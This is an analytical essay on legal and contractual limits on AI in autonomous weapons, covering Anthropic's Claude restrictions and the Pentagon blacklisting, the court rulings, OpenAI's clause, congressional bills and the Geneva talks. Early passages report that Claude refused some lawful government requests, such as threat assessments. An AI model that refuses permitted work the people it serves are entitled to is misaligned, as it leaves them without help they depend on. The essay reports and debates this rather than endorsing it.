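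The restriction on weapons was narrower than it may sound. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the conservative website PJ Media. A supervisor who watches a weapon and can stop it is arguably involved, so the restriction may have allowed weapons with a human on the loop. It certainly allowed Claude's work in Maven, where a person has to order each strike. The strike on the school in Minab would not have breached the restriction if, as the public record suggests, a person approved the target.

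The Pentagon mainly objected that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but kept its two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad added to the department's doubts.

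The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials, rather than suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a supplier's terms in the middle of a war. Even a restriction that seems clear in peacetime might be hard to apply. Experts already disagree about whether a ship's gun in automatic mode is fully autonomous, and a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide.

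Anthropic's best argument is that "all lawful use" gives very little protection against an unreliable weapon. The phrase would cover any autonomous weapon that senior officials had approved or for which the deputy secretary had waived the review. A company that expects its product to pick the wrong targets has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier.

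Claude's unexpected refusals support the Pentagon's case better than the restriction on weapons does. If a model declines to assess a threat during a crisis, its users may have no time to find a substitute. Planners should already know about a restriction the supplier has announced in advance, and they can choose a different model for that weapon.

### The blacklisting and the court rulings

President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on 27 February that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The war with Iran was then three days old, and Maven was still using Claude.

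Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. She found that the statute behind it, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not extend to a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

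On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority found that the statute does not require a bad motive, because it addresses what a supplier does to a product rather than why. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

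Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva reports that, in her view, a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers. Her reading fits the ordinary purpose of a supply-chain law, which is to keep out products that someone might secretly have compromised. The majority's reading is consistent with the word "manipulate" if that word covers any deliberate change to how a product works, but it would let the Pentagon find a risk in almost any commercial model, because every supplier trains its models to refuse some requests.

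Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering all options, including further review. Judge Lin's decision remained in effect because it concerned a different statute.

Neither court decided whether a weapon needs a human in the loop or on the loop, but the appeals ruling affects how suppliers can impose such a requirement. A supplier can enforce a contract term only if it learns of a breach, which is difficult when the customer runs the model on a classified network. If the model itself refuses the task, the supplier does not have to detect a breach, but the appeals court majority treated this type of restriction as manipulation. The majority also counted the unresolved contract dispute as a reason to doubt Claude's reliability, so a supplier that relied only on its contract could also be excluded.

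### What OpenAI's clause requires

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and published some of the terms. One clause bars the department from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause does not restrict this use where none of these requires human control.

If the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI model to direct a swarm of drones that searches for tanks and attacks them without human approval, no American statute would require a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09 would require senior review of the swarm and a design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment. If the officials approved it, commanders could exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Since policy would not require a person to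 approve each attack, the clause would not either.

If the officials had neither approved the swarm nor waived the review, the directive would already forbid the Pentagon to field it. The clause might then also give OpenAI a contractual complaint, if a missing review counts as a failure of "human control". That would be useful because nobody outside the department can normally enforce the directive, but it would not make the directive any stricter.

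The clause may do more for supervised weapons. If a service claimed the directive's exemption for operator-supervised weapons, policy would require human control in the form of a human on the loop, so the service could not let an OpenAI model run such a weapon with the stop control disabled.

The clause's effect also depends on which version of the policy it refers to. If it refers to whatever policy is current, the Pentagon can weaken OpenAI's terms by issuing the new directive that Trump ordered in June. If it refers to the policy in force at signing, later revisions cannot weaken the terms, but the 2023 directive did not require a human in the loop.

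A fair argument for OpenAI's approach is that elected officials should set the rules for weapons and suppliers should help enforce them. If Congress required a person to approve every attack, the clause would incorporate the stricter rule without renegotiation. A supplier that keeps its contract can also object from inside the programme, whereas Anthropic has no say over the models that replace Claude. But this approach makes OpenAI's promise depend almost entirely on lawmakers and Pentagon officials. A supplier could add a practical safeguard by keeping its model on remote servers, because a drone whose communications were jammed could not reach it.

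### What the Senate committee's text requires

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into the draft National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. Much of the language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their announcement, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026), linked their bill to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

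According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a method of intervening or terminating the operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate data for monitoring
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
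- operate in compliance with the laws of war, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

These provisions require people to supervise an attack and be able to stop it, but not to approve it first. An automatic gun with a working stop control could fire at a rocket while its operator watched and did nothing, and still meet every human-control requirement on the list.

The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase resembles the title of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and the committee used substantial parts of that bill. Responsibility does not imply approval either, since a captain is responsible for the ship's automatic gun even while asleep.

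Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a provision that sounds stronger, a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Its effect depends on the meaning of "appropriate", which the directive also leaves undefined. If commanders can incorporate their judgment by setting limits before launch, the ban does not require anyone to approve the attack.

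The draft would require a human decision only for nuclear weapons. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Software could still assess the warning that prompts a president to act, or recommend a response. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include it.

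A law requiring supervision would still improve on the directive in some respects. The Pentagon could not remove the requirement by issuing a new policy. The monitoring rules would make it harder to field a drone that keeps searching for targets after it loses its link, since nobody could watch or stop it. The required records could settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2, in which investigators could not tell whether a person had selected the target.

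The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Patriot units in Kuwait could have learned from such a repository about the false missile tracks that a battery in Jordan had seen, if commanders had read it. The draft would require the Pentagon's testing office to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

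### The exceptions in the Coons–Reed bill

Such rules depend heavily on their definitions and exceptions, as the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) shows. The committee largely followed this bill but did not copy every provision, so its draft may differ on these points.

The bill's apparent definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has two levels, which classify weapons by the risk their failure would pose to human life or safety. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk, and level 2 covers those that would pose moderate or high risk. Neither level specifies what an operator must know or do. Weapons at both levels go through the same review, so an official could classify a dangerous weapon correctly and still not know whether it has to wait for approval.

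The clearest duties are to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons and to keep a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), explains the requirement of human judgment as the ability to monitor a system, detect unintended behaviour and disengage it manually, which describes a human on the loop.

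The bill would exempt even a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if it meets three conditions. The defence secretary must review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable for its intended use than alternatives with continuous human supervision. The secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees, and none of them may object within 30 days. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo describing the same idea, in which oversight and manual override are necessary only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold".

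The exemption puts Congress on the loop, because the weapon goes ahead unless the committees act. Members would have thirty days, far longer than a missile crew gets, but they would have to judge a complicated weapon mainly on evidence from the department that wants to use it. Some exemptions are reasonable, because an unsupervised weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a supervised one could save lives. But a test can show that it makes fewer mistakes only in conditions like those of the test, and when nobody monitors a weapon, there is little warning when conditions change.

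Much like the directive, the bill also exempts supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, if they select only materiel targets. However, it omits the directive's condition that they be defending a base or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard. The bill would let an under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review during a real conflict, while the directive's waiver for urgent needs does not cover the legal review.

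In other ways, the bill is stricter. A service would need a first review before building a prototype of an autonomous weapon. Each approval would expire after three years, and previously exempt weapons would need a new review unless they fitted one of the bill's own exceptions. The reviews would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which might include targeting software such as Maven. But the bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the Pentagon could argue that this exception covers Maven.

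### A House bill that names the human in the loop

In July, House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a separate bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon.

The word "or" makes the requirement much weaker. The Pentagon could comply by providing oversight alone, without approval or a human in the loop. A law could therefore contain the words "human-in-the-loop" and still permit every supervised weapon the United States has.

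A more demanding part of the bill would require commanders, for the first five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt. If verification must come before an attack, a person would have to act before any such target could be attacked. The requirement also addresses a weakness of relying on approval alone, which an officer can give by pressing a button without looking at any independent evidence.

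The bill would require a second source that does not use AI, but it would not require that source to be independent or correct. The database that listed the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard building was a conventional record that people had failed to update. If an officer had checked Maven's recommendation against that database, the check might have satisfied the bill without revealing that the building was a school. The rule would work better if it required a current source that had not contributed to the original recommendation.

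### Where the defence bill stands

The Senate committee advanced its draft by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House version orders the Pentagon to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons. That order would bind the Pentagon much less than the Senate's text because the Pentagon would choose the wording of the updates.

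In late November, Congress was still working on a version that both chambers could accept, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The midterm elections have made the outcome harder to predict, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists total defence spending as the most contentious issue, followed by Congress's response to possible new military action against Iran.

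The negotiations were unfinished in early December. Support for including the Autonomous Warfare Command looked tenuous by then, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it. The provisions on human control could return in that case, since Democrats wrote most of them, but they are not binding until Congress passes a bill.

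### Geneva: the duty that negotiators removed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The draft text of September 2026 was the closest these talks had come to an instrument. The Washington Post reported that the American and Russian delegations had secured the removal of a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described the text that states were to consider in November as a possible basis for a future instrument, and asked whether it would be another missed opportunity.

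The deleted duty mattered because it required a person to act. If verification had to come before an attack, a weapon could not attack an AI-identified target while its operator did nothing. This is close to, but not the same as, having a human in the loop. An officer might verify that an object was a tank while software decided whether and when to attack it. Staff might also verify a whole list of targets days before a strike, as the Pentagon's ordinary targeting process allows.

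The American reasoning probably resembles the argument in the paper that the United States submitted to the same talks in 2018, which defended a flexible standard of human judgment. A universal duty of verification would set one level of human judgment for every weapon and could stop a ship from firing automatically at a fast missile that appears at the horizon.

That is a strong objection to a duty without exceptions, but a weaker reason to delete the duty altogether, because states could have exempted defence against incoming missiles. The House bill takes this approach, requiring verification of AI-generated targets but exempting missile defence. Under the bill, ships could still fire automatically at incoming missiles, but someone would have to check a building before an attack planned weeks in advance.

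American officials could also object that other countries might sign the rule and ignore it. Compliance would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because they cannot tell from a drone's hardware whether its software waited for a person during a particular attack. South Korea's sentry robot raised the same difficulty. States therefore have a reason to require records of each attack, although few would want to show them to an enemy.

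### The November conference

The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

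The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group could recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

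The mandate is progress because the experts now have to produce an instrument. But the countries that opposed binding negotiations still have a veto, and the mandate does not require the experts to restore the duty to verify. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, so the obstacle in Geneva is the consensus rule more than a lack of support.

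States could avoid the veto by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States joined neither of those treaties and could stay out of this one too. The treaty might still influence American allies, who would have to consider whether they could take part in operations that used the banned weapons.

### Meaningful human control as a legal rule

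Campaigners and some states want a treaty to require meaningful human control. The phrase is meant to exclude approval by a person who doesn't understand the target, and supervision that comes too late to stop an attack. This can be a stricter requirement than having a human in the loop, because an officer who approves a target after a 20-second glance is in the loop but may not have meaningful control.

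"Meaningful" is difficult to turn into a rule that a commander can follow. A workable definition would have to specify what the person must know about the target, how much time they need and what the weapon does if they do not respond. These details could differ between a ship's gun and a planned air strike. Without them, governments could interpret "meaningful" as freely as the Pentagon can interpret "appropriate".

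The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict others, according to A News. A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than a general standard of control, because nobody would have to measure how carefully an operator was paying attention. Such a ban would not have protected the pilots whom Patriot shot down, because the system was designed to attack aircraft and missiles. Restrictions on such weapons would still have to define adequate control.

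### Who would be bound, and by whom

The proposals differ most in who could make the Pentagon comply.

| Attempt | Who is bound | What a person must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's restriction | The Pentagon, while it uses Claude on those terms | Be involved in selecting and engaging targets, possibly only as a supervisor | Anthropic, by refusing service or going to court |
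| OpenAI's clause | The Pentagon, when it uses OpenAI's models | Whatever law, regulation or policy already requires | OpenAI, under its contract |
| Senate committee's draft | The Pentagon, if the bill passes | Supervise weapons, and make any decision to launch nuclear weapons | Congress, mainly through hearings and funding |
| House bill | The Pentagon, if the bill passes | Oversee or approve lethal attacks, and verify AI-generated targets for five years | Congress, by the same means |
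| Deleted Geneva duty | States that accepted the instrument | Verify targets identified by AI | Other states, mainly through diplomatic pressure |
| November mandate in Geneva | No one yet, as far as weapons are concerned | Nothing | No one |

A supplier can act fastest because it can withdraw its product without waiting for a vote, but the Pentagon can then switch to another supplier. Congress can bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it uses, though it would probably have to enforce any limits through its control of funding, because courts might be reluctant to hear cases about how commanders conduct a war. Of the three approaches, only a treaty could also bind America's rivals.

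Whoever enforces the rule has to find out whether a person acted, what that person saw and how long they had to decide. Months after Minab, even members of Congress were still trying to obtain the Pentagon's findings. The Senate draft's requirement to record the data and logic behind target selection would help, but those records cover only the machine's choice. To judge the human part of the decision, enforcers would also need a record of what the operator looked at before the weapon fired.
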